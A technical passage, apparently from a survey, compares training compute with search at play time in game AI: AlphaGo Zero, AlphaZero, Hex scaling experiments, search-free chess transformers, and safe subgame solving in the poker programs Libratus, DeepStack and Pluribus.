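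Comparing two networks of the new design, one trained on human games and the other through self-play, is a fairer test of whether human data helps. The network trained on human games predicted 54.3 percent of professional players' moves, and the self-play network predicted 49.0 percent. But when both played with search, the self-play program was stronger within its first 24 hours of training.

### Search per move in training and in matches

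Searches were much shorter in training than in matches. Each training search ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. In the tournament that produced the ratings, AlphaGo Zero had 5 seconds per move, more than twelve times as long, on one machine with four TPUs, Google's neural-network chips. In its match against the Lee version, which ran on 48 TPUs, each side had two hours plus overtime. Over a game of 150 moves, the two hours allow about a minute and a half per move, or about 240 times as long as in training. The version that beat Fan Hui needed still more power than the Lee version, over 40,000 watts compared with about 10,000 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

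Training took a lot of computation because it required so many searches. At roughly 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games contain about 735 million searches, which would take nine years if run one after another. DeepMind completed them in three days by playing many games at once.

A brief search is enough for training because it only has to improve on the network's own choice, and the improvements accumulate. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) notes that very short searches mostly repeat what the network already prefers, so it learns little from them, while deep ones take too much computation to run in sufficient numbers. Braun's chess program began with 300 simulations per training move and ended with 600.

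### The network alone against the full system

The rating tournament included AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing the move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full system's.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites the 2,130-point gap as a sign of how much computation at the time of use matters. Five seconds of search did make this network far stronger, but the program's strength can't be divided into 3,055 points from preparation and 2,130 from search, because the network had learned its moves from billions of earlier searches. Measuring the two contributions separately would require a network of the same design that learned from self-play without search, and Silver and colleagues report no such run. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain. Taken literally, it means that the network alone would win about one game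 in 200,000 against the full program, which no tournament of practical size could check directly.

AlphaGo Zero's network alone came within 89 rating points of the whole system that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 GPUs. Training had therefore made a single network evaluation nearly as strong as the earlier program's large search. Search during play also added more than it had before. In the 2016 tests on a single machine, the full search had raised the rating of AlphaGo's policy network by 1,373 points. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the hardware and the networks differ, but there is no sign that better training had made search during play redundant.

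### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separately trained network for each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The researchers changed the value output to predict an expected result, to allow for draws, and stopped using the symmetries of the Go board. They also dropped the 55 percent test and let the latest network produce all the training games. They used 5,000 TPUs to generate those games and 64 newer ones to train the network. With a minute per move on four TPUs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against Stockfish's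 70 million, and gained more strength than Stockfish from extra time per move.

### Hex: exchanging training for search

None of these tests shows how much extra training would replace a given amount of search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, where two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and researchers can adjust its difficulty by changing the size of the board.

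Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the training runs varied in length. Saving each model at several stages of training gave 2,800 players. Each pair of players for the same board size played 1,024 games, about 700 million games in total, with a search of 64 nodes per move. The best players also faced MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and Jones set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale.

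Between random and perfect play, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. These relations were regular enough to predict results on larger boards from those on smaller ones.

The slope of 500 points is close to that of a simple model in which two players each draw one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two times in three. A player with $n$ times the compute wins with odds of $n$ to 1, which corresponds to exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same figure as a baseline for repeated independent attempts at a task. Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly, with each player having a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, but treats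 the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

To measure the trade-off between compute in training and compute during play, Jones took saved players for the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 node to 512. A player with ten times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the compute during play to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single node. Conversely, ten times the compute during play could replace about a sevenfold increase in training compute.

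This trade-off is between ratios, and the absolute amounts of compute are very different. Jones's largest training runs on the 9×9 board used about 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, while one evaluation of a network big enough for perfect play takes about 500,000. With that network, cutting a search from 480 nodes to 32 saves roughly 220 million operations per move. If the cut requires raising training from 10<sup>16</sup> operations to 10<sup>17</sup>, the savings match the extra training only after about 400 million moves. Jones was at first surprised that the two kinds of compute were so easy to exchange, given how much less of it search uses. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that may come up.

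The result has narrow support because it comes from a side experiment on one board size of one simple game, with networks that were tiny by the standards of Go programs. Jones also used a modified tree search that needs fewer nodes and relies less on the network's priors. Each player's rating levelled off once its search was large enough, so the exchange rate holds only within a range. Jones trained all the models with 64-node searches, and so did not test whether deeper searches in training would change the rate.

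Network size is part of the same choice. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, two other small board games. If their results carried over to Go and chess, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger and stopping training sooner. Neumann and Gros note that the games may differ too much for this to hold. A larger network also slows every simulation during play, so a smaller one may be better when time per move is limited.

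### Chess measurements from 2026

Braun measured what search adds to a chess program over a much wider range than Jones tested. The program's network has 6.3 million parameters and took two and a half days to train on eight consumer GPUs, which cost 43 dollars to rent. *Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that training AlphaZero probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Braun rated the program in 100-game matches against Stockfish at fixed search limits, and did the same for a network with 13.4 times fewer parameters, trained on the program's self-play data.

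| Searches per move | Full network (Elo) | Small network (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2925 | – |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 2697 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 2873 |

The first hundred searches added 798 points, and the last tenfold increase added 137. Part of this flattening may come from the measurements, because the larger searches explored up to 16 leaves at once, which can make each one less effective, and frequent draws compress ratings at the top level of chess. But extra search did not make up for a weaker network here. With 100,000 searches, the small network was no stronger than the full one with 1,000. The small network needs less computation per evaluation, but not a hundred times less, so it used more computation in total for the same result or a worse one.

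In another 2026 experiment, adding search appeared to improve play more than adding training data or enlarging the network. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a working paper posted on a chess programming forum, kept one small network fixed and varied the search. The first 800 simulations added 286 rating points, and each further doubling, up to 12,800 simulations, added about 55 to 65. Eight times more training data added about 90 points, and making the network up to twice as large made no measurable difference. The ratings have margins of error of 76 to 115 points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step.

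The two experiments found similar gains from search. Alsakka's program gained about 190 points per tenfold increase, and Braun's gained 189 when its search went from 1,000 to 10,000. The results seem to disagree because Alsakka compared search with modest changes in data and network size, while Braun compared it with much larger differences in network size. How much search a stronger network can replace evidently depends on where a program starts, and a fixed rate like the one in Hex may not hold across a game as large as chess.

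Neither experiment varies training compute and search together, as Jones's did. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, from October 2026, still mentions only the work of Jones and of Neumann and Gros on how AlphaZero scales. Jang's *AutoGo* reports preliminary signs that strength in Go rises regularly with both training and search, but gives no figures.

One measurement outside games comes close to the Hex rate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares language models on a set of difficult science questions. One model reached a score with 111,300 tokens of output, and a smaller model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million to match it, about 14 times as many. But each token usually takes more compute to produce with a larger model, so the ratio in compute is probably smaller.

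### Chess networks that play without search

In the Hex study, search can be reduced no further than a single node, where the network has to play on its own. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how strong such a player could become in chess. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position and a legal move, it predicts the chance of winning after that move. To play, the program scores every legal move once and picks the best, without examining any replies.

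It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Memorisation cannot explain its play, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The training data came from search, however. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a searching engine, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The transformer learned to predict the results of these searches, so the searching was done once, before training, instead of at every move during play.

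A tournament among several programs, all rated on one scale, included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, each with and without search. The ratings show how much of their strength the two programs keep without search.

| Program | Without search (Elo) | With search (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |
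| AlphaZero, policy output only | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy output only | 2292 | 2858 |

The transformer was rated 412 points below Stockfish, the engine that had labelled its training data, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy is not yet possible. Its rating was about the same as that of Leela's network playing without search, which had learned from self-play with tree search instead of from Stockfish. Adding a search of just 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating by 566 points.

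Later networks have become stronger without search. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Leela's developers trained transformers to play well rather than to copy an engine. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, one of the project's networks, reaches grandmaster level with its policy output alone. BT4 comes from the AlphaZero line of training, so search during training shaped its moves. The top engines still search during play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, from an engine rating list that is not comparable with Lichess ratings.

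## Libratus and DeepStack: solving part of a poker hand during play

A poker program cannot simply search from the current situation as a chess or Go program can, even late in a hand, when the rest of the game is small enough to search to the end. Brown and Sandholm show why with Coin Toss, a game simple enough to work out by hand.

### Coin Toss

A fair coin lands Heads or Tails, and only Alice sees it. She can sell the coin or play on. Selling earns her 50 cents from Bob if the coin landed Heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed Tails. If she plays on, Bob guesses how the coin landed, and the loser pays the winner a dollar. Bob can also forfeit, which costs him a dollar either way. He should never do that, but a poor blueprint might have him forfeit.

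If Alice plays on, the remaining part of the game tree is a *subgame*. In poker, a subgame usually begins at a *public state*, the set of all game states that an outside observer who sees no private cards cannot tell apart. Here the public state contains two game states, one for Heads and one for Tails. The payoffs in the subgame are symmetrical, so a search confined to it would give Bob no reason to guess one side more often than the other.

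Yet Bob's best strategy is to guess Heads a quarter of the time and Tails three quarters of the time. If he always guessed Heads, Alice would sell when the coin landed Heads and play on when it landed Tails, for an average of 75 cents. If he always guessed Tails, she would do the reverse and average 25 cents. Against this mix of guesses, playing on earns her an average of 50 cents with Heads and costs her an average of 50 cents with Tails. Selling gives her the same amounts, so she averages zero whatever she does. Bob cannot hold her to less, because she can average zero by selling every coin.

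If selling instead cost Alice 50 cents with Heads and earned her 50 cents with Tails, Bob should guess Heads three quarters of the time. His best strategy depends on what Alice could have earned by selling, even though the guessing subgame is unchanged and she can no longer sell once he has to guess.

Knowing the right belief distribution would not be enough either. In an equilibrium where Alice sometimes plays on, she must do so equally often with Heads and with Tails, or Bob would favour the more common one. Bob therefore believes each is 50 percent likely, so every mixture of guesses gives him the same expected payoff, but only one prevents Alice from exploiting him.

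### Unsafe search

Brown and Sandholm give Coin Toss a deliberately poor blueprint. Alice plays on three quarters of the time when the coin lands Heads and half the time when it lands Tails. Bob guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Alice's best reply to Bob's strategy is to sell the coin for 50 cents when it lands Heads and play on when it lands Tails, which also earns her 50 cents on average. Since the equilibrium value of the game is zero, Bob's blueprint has an exploitability of 50 cents.

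*Unsafe* subgame solving assumes that both players followed the blueprint until the subgame began. Under that assumption, the coin is Heads with probability 3/5 when Alice plays on, so Bob's best strategy is always to guess Heads. Alice can then sell the coin when it lands Heads and play on when it lands Tails, winning a dollar each time she plays. This raises her average to 75 cents, so the search has given Bob a worse strategy than the blueprint.

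It is a mistake to treat the opponent's past behaviour as fixed, because Alice can change how she reaches the subgame without Bob being able to detect it.

### Offering the opponent the blueprint's value

*Safe* methods guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling introduced the first of the methods that Brown and Sandholm build on, called re-solving. It has three steps:

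1. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program calculates what she could earn in the subgame with her best reply to the blueprint. In Coin Toss, this is zero for Heads and 50 cents for Tails.
2. It builds an enlarged game that deals the opponent a hand and offers her a choice. She can take the value from the first step and stop, or enter the subgame and play it out. Each hand comes up as often as it would if she had always tried to reach this point.
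3. It solves the enlarged game and uses its own side of the solution in the real one.

If Bob always guessed Heads in the enlarged game, Alice would enter with Tails and win a dollar instead of 50 cents. The solution therefore has to keep her from gaining by entering, whether the coin is Heads or Tails. Bob can always do this, since repeating the blueprint is enough.

In Coin Toss, these limits require Bob to guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time. The blueprint meets them, so re-solving may return it unchanged, including its useless forfeits. Re-solving was originally meant to save memory, so it didn't need to improve on the blueprint. A program could discard its strategy for a subgame, keep only the values at the subgame's start, and reconstruct an equally good strategy when needed.

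*Maximum-margin* solving, from 2016, has a stricter goal. A hand's margin is the amount by which the new strategy lowers the opponent's value for that hand compared with the blueprint, and the method makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Bob then guesses Heads 5/8 of the time and Tails 3/8, which lowers Alice's value by 25 cents with either side of the coin. Her best reply to the whole strategy now earns her an average of 37.5 cents.

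Bob is still defending against Heads more than he needs to. Against the blueprint, Alice earns nothing on average by playing on with Heads, although she could have sold the coin for 50 cents. Brown and Sandholm call this 50-cent difference a *gift*. Bob can let the value to Alice of playing on with Heads rise by up to that amount without giving her a reason to do it. Brown and Sandholm's method, *reach* subgame solving, adds gifts to the values offered in the enlarged game, so Bob can defend better against Tails.

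Gifts matter in poker because players should have folded many hands before reaching the subgame. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, give the example of a two and a seven of different suits, which a player should fold at once. A program searching late in a hand can let those cards do slightly better, as long as folding them at the start would still have been the better choice.

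The program must limit how much of a gift it returns in each subgame, because searching whichever subgame comes up amounts to changing its strategy in all of them. If one mistake by the opponent can lead to many subgames, depending on the next card, the program may raise the opponent's expected value in each, but the sum of those increases, weighted by the subgames' probabilities, must not exceed the original gift.

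The table compares the methods in Coin Toss. The last column shows Alice's average payoff when she plays her best reply, which equals the exploitability of Bob's strategy.

| Bob's strategy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Alice's average (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Re-solving | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | the rest, if any | 25 to 50 |
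| Maximum-margin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Reach, with maximum margin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 25 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Maximum-margin solving is not always better than re-solving, because re-solving permits some strategies, such as an even split, that are less exploitable than the one with the largest margin. The equilibrium strategy also satisfies the looser limits that come from adding the gift, but maximising the smallest margin rules it out.

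### Estimates instead of guarantees

All of these limits are based on what the opponent could win against the blueprint, so a poor blueprint lets her win too much. Brown and Sandholm found that search usually works better when the limits are based instead on estimates of what each hand would be worth if both players played well.

Such estimates can be accurate even when the blueprint is a weak strategy. In a two-round version of no-limit hold'em, perfect play earns the second player about 37 mbb/game. An abstraction with 0.02 percent of the game's size produced a first-player strategy that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 mbb/game, but the abstraction's estimate of the second player's winnings under perfect play was 35 mbb/game.

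Using estimates weakens the guarantee. If no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$, maximum-margin search produces a strategy at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the best one obtainable by changing only the subgames. If the estimates are bad, that strategy could be more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm reduce this risk by treating each estimate as uncertain. The search can then allow a tiny loss against one hand for a large gain against another, which rigid limits would forbid.

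They tested the methods on smaller versions of no-limit hold'em, for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. The blueprints grouped similar hands into "buckets" after the last shared cards were dealt, while the search considered every hand separately. In the two-round game, the blueprint sorted 1.3 million situations for each sequence of bets into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets. The three-round blueprint in the table had 20,000 buckets for 55 million situations.

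| Exploitability (mbb/game) | Two rounds, 200 buckets | Two rounds, 2,000 buckets | Two rounds, 30,000 buckets | Three rounds, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maximum-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach, with maximum margin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
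| Reach, with uncertain estimates | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe search beat all the strictly safe methods in three of the four columns. In the fourth, which used the most detailed of the two-round blueprints, it made the blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A better blueprint therefore led to a much worse result. In a smaller two-round game with the same number of buckets, unsafe search cut exploitability by a factor of 17, compared with 4 for reach with uncertain estimates. A program playing full-sized poker cannot measure which of these outcomes it is getting.

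### When the quality of the blueprint matters

In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) examined the same contrast over a wider range of blueprints. They used three small games: Leduc hold'em (a poker game with a six-card deck), Goofspiel (a bidding game, here with five cards per player) and a small version of Liar's Dice. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated another 20 at random, then measured exploitability after search.

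Unsafe search did well with poor blueprints, but its results got worse as the blueprints improved. Rock-Paper-Scissors shows why safe methods struggle with a poor blueprint. Suppose the opponent chooses first and in secret, and the blueprint always answers with Rock. Rock beats Scissors every time, and a safe method must not let the opponent do better with Scissors than she did against the blueprint. Only always playing Rock meets that condition, so the safe methods return the same strategy, even though it always loses to Paper.

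The danger in Coin Toss probably explains why unsafe search can be exploitable even with a good blueprint. Near an equilibrium, a player's beliefs leave it almost indifferent between several actions, and unsafe search does not ensure that it mixes them in a way an opponent cannot exploit.

Kubíček and colleagues propose a way to get most of the benefit of both approaches. The enlarged game in re-solving can have many equilibria, as Coin Toss illustrates. They all have the same value in that game, but some leave the player much more exploitable in the real one. An ordinary solver may return any of them, because an equilibrium doesn't require good play against hands that the equilibrium opponent never brings into the subgame.

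Their solver makes the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally, in proportion to a *prior*, and shrinks this forced probability towards zero. If the prior comes from the blueprint, the solution uses the blueprint's beliefs, as unsafe search does, but only within the limits that keep re-solving safe. In Coin Toss, Bob would guess Heads three quarters of the time and never forfeit. This moves him towards the unsafe answer, but the limit on Tails stops him from reaching it, and his exploitability stays at the blueprint's 50 cents instead of rising to 75.

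In the three test games, choosing equilibria this way sometimes reduced exploitability to less than half that of an ordinary solver. Re-solving with the blueprint as the prior kept its guarantee and performed about as well as unsafe search. In Leduc hold'em, it also beat maximum-margin solving with the same prior. It took more CFR iterations to converge, but even when stopped early, it did no worse than without a prior.

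The researchers also played the methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, where each search stopped before the end of the game. Unsafe search did well in Goofspiel and badly in Liar's Dice, while maximum-margin solving did the opposite. Re-solving with the blueprint prior did well in both. These games are still tiny compared with no-limit hold'em, and Kubíček and colleagues leave testing the methods in hold'em to future work.

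### Answering a bet that the blueprint does not contain

Grouping hands introduces errors into a blueprint, and so does leaving out most of the possible bets, since human opponents can still make them. Poker programs used to round such a bet to the nearest size in the abstraction, but the right response to a $150 bet may differ a good deal from the right response to a bet of either $100 or $200.

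*Nested* subgame solving computes a reply to the actual bet. The program builds a subgame that begins just after the bet and offers the opponent, for each hand she might hold, the value of the best action in the abstraction. It aims to leave her no better off for choosing a bet outside the abstraction. If she makes another such bet later in the hand, the program repeats the procedure inside the subgame it has just solved.

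Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of nested search in a two-round game with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. They removed the 0.75 size from one player's abstraction. The leading method for rounding bets left that player exploitable by 1,465 mbb/game. Nested search reduced this to 119 with reach solving, 122 with maximum-margin solving and 150 with re-solving.

Unsafe search reached 148, but it needed a larger subgame. It relies on the probability that the opponent would have made the bet with each possible hand, and a blueprint has no such probability for a bet it does not contain. The search therefore has to start from the decision before the bet. If the bet is the first action, the search has to solve the whole game again.

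### Libratus

Libratus combined a large blueprint with nested search and had a third part that repaired the blueprint overnight.

The blueprint reduced about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points to 10<sup>12</sup>. Brown and Sandholm kept every hand distinct in the first two betting rounds, which have relatively few situations. They grouped 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets in the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth. They took most of the bet sizes from earlier top programs. Libratus then computed its strategy through self-play with Monte Carlo CFR, which samples parts of the game tree in each iteration.

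In the first two rounds, Libratus usually played the blueprint and rounded its opponents' bets to a nearby size. Searching in those rounds would have required grouping hands that the blueprint already treated separately. From the third round onwards, or earlier if no further bets were possible, Libratus searched to the end of the game with every hand distinct, and it searched again after each bet by the opponent. In these rounds, it used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth.

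Libratus's first search on reaching the third round was unsafe, because that worked well in practice and required less preparation, and its later searches were safe. Pluribus later used a modified form of unsafe search. Libratus also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8 percent when it first searched in a hand, so that opponents had to keep adapting to new sizes.

The repair module worked on the rounding errors that remained in early play. Each night of the match, it looked for first-round bets that the opponents had made often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It usually had time to compute replies to three of these bets, and it added the replies that were ready by morning. The module used the opponents' bets to find weaknesses in Libratus, but it didn't try to exploit the opponents' own weaknesses. It computed the new replies to approximate an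 equilibrium, so they would work against any opponent.

Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the project used about 25 million core-hours in total. About 13 million went to experiments and evaluation, 6 million to the blueprint, and about 3 million each to search and overnight repair. The blueprint took somewhat less computation than Cepheus, which used 900 core-years (7.9 million core-hours). During play, the search used 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game.

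Brown and Sandholm measured how much search contributed by playing several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with unlikely actions removed in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
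| Nested search, using only bet sizes known to Baby Tartanian8 | 59 ± 28 |
| Nested search, using all its bet sizes | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint took 6 million core-hours to compute and played no better than the previous champion. Search added about 70 mbb/game. Very little of this gain came from using bets the champion was unprepared for, since Libratus won almost as much when it avoided them. Removing unlikely actions also improved the blueprint's results, but it made the blueprint's play more predictable and therefore easier to exploit, and the full program did not remove them in these rounds.

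In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, four leading specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. The players shared 200,000 dollars in prize money, most of it divided according to their results to give them a reason to play well. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game and beat each of them individually. It finished 1.8 million dollars ahead in chips, according to HPCwire's *CMU Paper Reveals Libratus Winning Poker Strategy* (2017), although the chips had no cash value.

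If the hands were independent, such a result would occur by chance about once in 5,000 matches between equally skilled sides. The hands were not entirely independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin was very large. Two years earlier, professionals had beaten a program called Claudico by 91 mbb/game. All three parts of Libratus were working during its match, so the score does not show how much the overnight repairs contributed.

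### DeepStack

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, solved a new subgame at every decision instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. It played one action from each solution and discarded the rest. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) called this method *continual re-solving* in *DeepStack*.

Re-solving normally takes its limits from a blueprint. DeepStack instead carried two sets of numbers through the hand. One was a belief distribution over its own cards, as an observer who knew its strategy would see them. The other was an upper limit on what the opponent could earn with each of her possible hands. It updated them by simple rules:

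- After its own action, it adjusted the beliefs about its cards by how likely each hand was to take that action. It replaced the opponent's limits with the values it had just computed for the action.
- After a new shared card, it switched to the values it had computed for that card and ruled out any hand that contained it.
- After the opponent's action, it changed nothing.

DeepStack could ignore the opponent's action here because the enlarged game lets her decide which hands to bring into the subgame, and the limits already hold for each hand however she played it. The program therefore did not need to interpret her bet or round it to a preset size, and it started each new search from the actual pot.

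Early in a hand, the search still could not solve to the end, so it stopped at the end of the current betting round and used neural networks to value the leaf nodes. Because a hand's value at a leaf depends on what both players might hold, the networks received the pot size, the shared cards and a probability distribution over each player's possible hands. They returned a value for each hand either player could hold, instead of one number for the whole position.

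CFR changes both players' strategies in each iteration, which changes the beliefs at the leaves. DeepStack therefore had to run its network again for every leaf in each iteration. Pluribus later dealt with the same problem by letting players choose among several continuation strategies at a leaf.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is below $\epsilon$ and each search runs $T$ iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

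$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. Better networks and longer searches therefore bring the strategy as close to an equilibrium as desired. The program that played people did not meet the conditions of the proof, because it considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. This reduced a search from as many as 10<sup>17</sup> decision points to about 10<sup>7</sup>, which a single consumer graphics card could handle in less than five seconds.

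DeepStack also relaxed the safety limits in some searches. When it was first to act in a round, its solver usually assumed that the opponent held hands in the proportions estimated by the previous search. This speeds up solving but loses the safety guarantee if the estimate is wrong. DeepStack's designers also tried maximum-margin solving, but re-solving did better in early tests. Kubíček and colleagues suggest this is because maximizing the margin can exclude good strategies even when the values at the leaves are perfect.

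The team trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. They first generated 10 million random situations just after the fourth shared card and solved them all, which took 175 core-years. They also randomized the beliefs in these situations, because CFR passes through many implausible beliefs on its way to a solution. The network trained on these results then supplied the leaf values for solving a million situations one round earlier, after the third shared card. That took half a GPU-year of computing, spread over 20 GPUs. Another network sped up decisions before any shared cards appeared.

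Generating the data for the first network took about 1.5 million core-hours, a quarter of what Libratus needed for its blueprint. In the last two rounds, Libratus used its blueprint only for the values of hands, which were also all that DeepStack's networks provided. But a blueprint holds values for only one pair of strategies, while DeepStack's networks could estimate them for any beliefs that came up, so DeepStack could search from the first decision of the hand.

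Nobody can calculate DeepStack's exploitability exactly, so Moravčík and colleagues used *local best response*, a method that looks for profitable replies assuming that nobody will bet again. It finds only some weaknesses, so it gives a lower bound on exploitability. Against three programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, it won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/game, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750. Against DeepStack, it lost by more than 350 mbb/game in every version of the test. DeepStack could still have weaknesses that only a more thorough method would find.

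The same test helps to show where the older programs went wrong. One program distinguished every hand but considered only two bet sizes, a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. Local best response could not beat it with those bets, but won 2,403 mbb/game with other sizes because the program misinterpreted them, and distinguishing every hand was little help.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by 492 mbb/game. Luck has a large effect over so few hands, so the margin of error was 220. The team therefore used AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from the cards and from DeepStack's own random choices, and subtracts it without biasing the average. The adjusted figure was 486 ± 40.

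The adjustment greatly changed some individual results. Martin Sturc, who placed first among the players, won 515 mbb/game in actual chips, but the adjusted estimate was a loss of 70 ± 119 mbb/game. Eleven players finished their 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat all of them except Sturc by a statistically significant margin.

Schmid describes DeepStack as the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, while Brown and Sandholm claim the first victory over top professionals for Libratus. Both descriptions are accurate. DeepStack played first and won by more than three times as much, but this does not show that it was the stronger program. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game and that its developers never showed it beating the best earlier programs. Only the top three players against DeepStack could win a prize, with 5,000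 Canadian dollars for first place, and two thirds of the participants did not finish their matches.

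## Pluribus before play: computing the blueprint strategy

Brown and Sandholm used about 6 million core-hours to compute the blueprint for Libratus, which played against one opponent. Two years later, they computed the blueprint for Pluribus, which played against five, in 12,400 core-hours. They could accept a much coarser blueprint for Pluribus because it searched in every betting round after the first, whereas Libratus usually didn't start searching until the third.

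Six-player no-limit hold'em has the same cards and four betting rounds as the two-player game. Each player starts every hand with $10,000. One player puts in a small blind of $50 and the next a big blind of $100, and these positions move around the table after every hand. Players can fold, call by matching the largest contribution so far, or raise. A raise must be at least $100 and at least as large as the previous raise in that round. A betting round ends when all players still in the hand have put in the same amount. If only one player remains, that player takes the pot. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins it after the last round.

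### Fewer bets and fewer hands

The blueprint is a strategy for an abstraction of this game. At each decision point, the abstraction allows folding, calling and between one and 14 sizes of raise, each a fraction of the pot. Brown and Sandholm chose the sizes by hand, based on which ones earlier versions of Pluribus had used with significant probability (*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). The abstraction has an especially large number of raise sizes in the first betting round, where Pluribus usually plays directly from the blueprint. In the last two rounds, the first raise can only be half the pot, the whole pot or all-in, and any later raise must be the whole pot or all-in.

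This leaves 664,845,654 possible sequences of actions, of which self-play reached 413,507,309, or 62 percent. Except in the small first round, the program set aside memory for a sequence only when self-play first reached it. Brown and Sandholm say that this cut memory use by more than half, although one would expect a saving of 38 percent from the two counts alone.

The second kind of abstraction groups the cards. In the first round, the blueprint merges hands only if they are identical apart from the names of the suits, which loses no information, and treats the remaining 169 starting hands separately. In each later round, it sorts the combinations of private and shared cards into 200 buckets and plays every hand in a bucket the same way.

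| Betting round | Strategically different card situations | Buckets | Average situations per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 1 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 200 | 6,434 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 200 | about 276,000 |
| Fourth | 2,428,287,420 | 200 | about 12 million |

Libratus's blueprint, by comparison, had more than a million buckets in each of the last two rounds.

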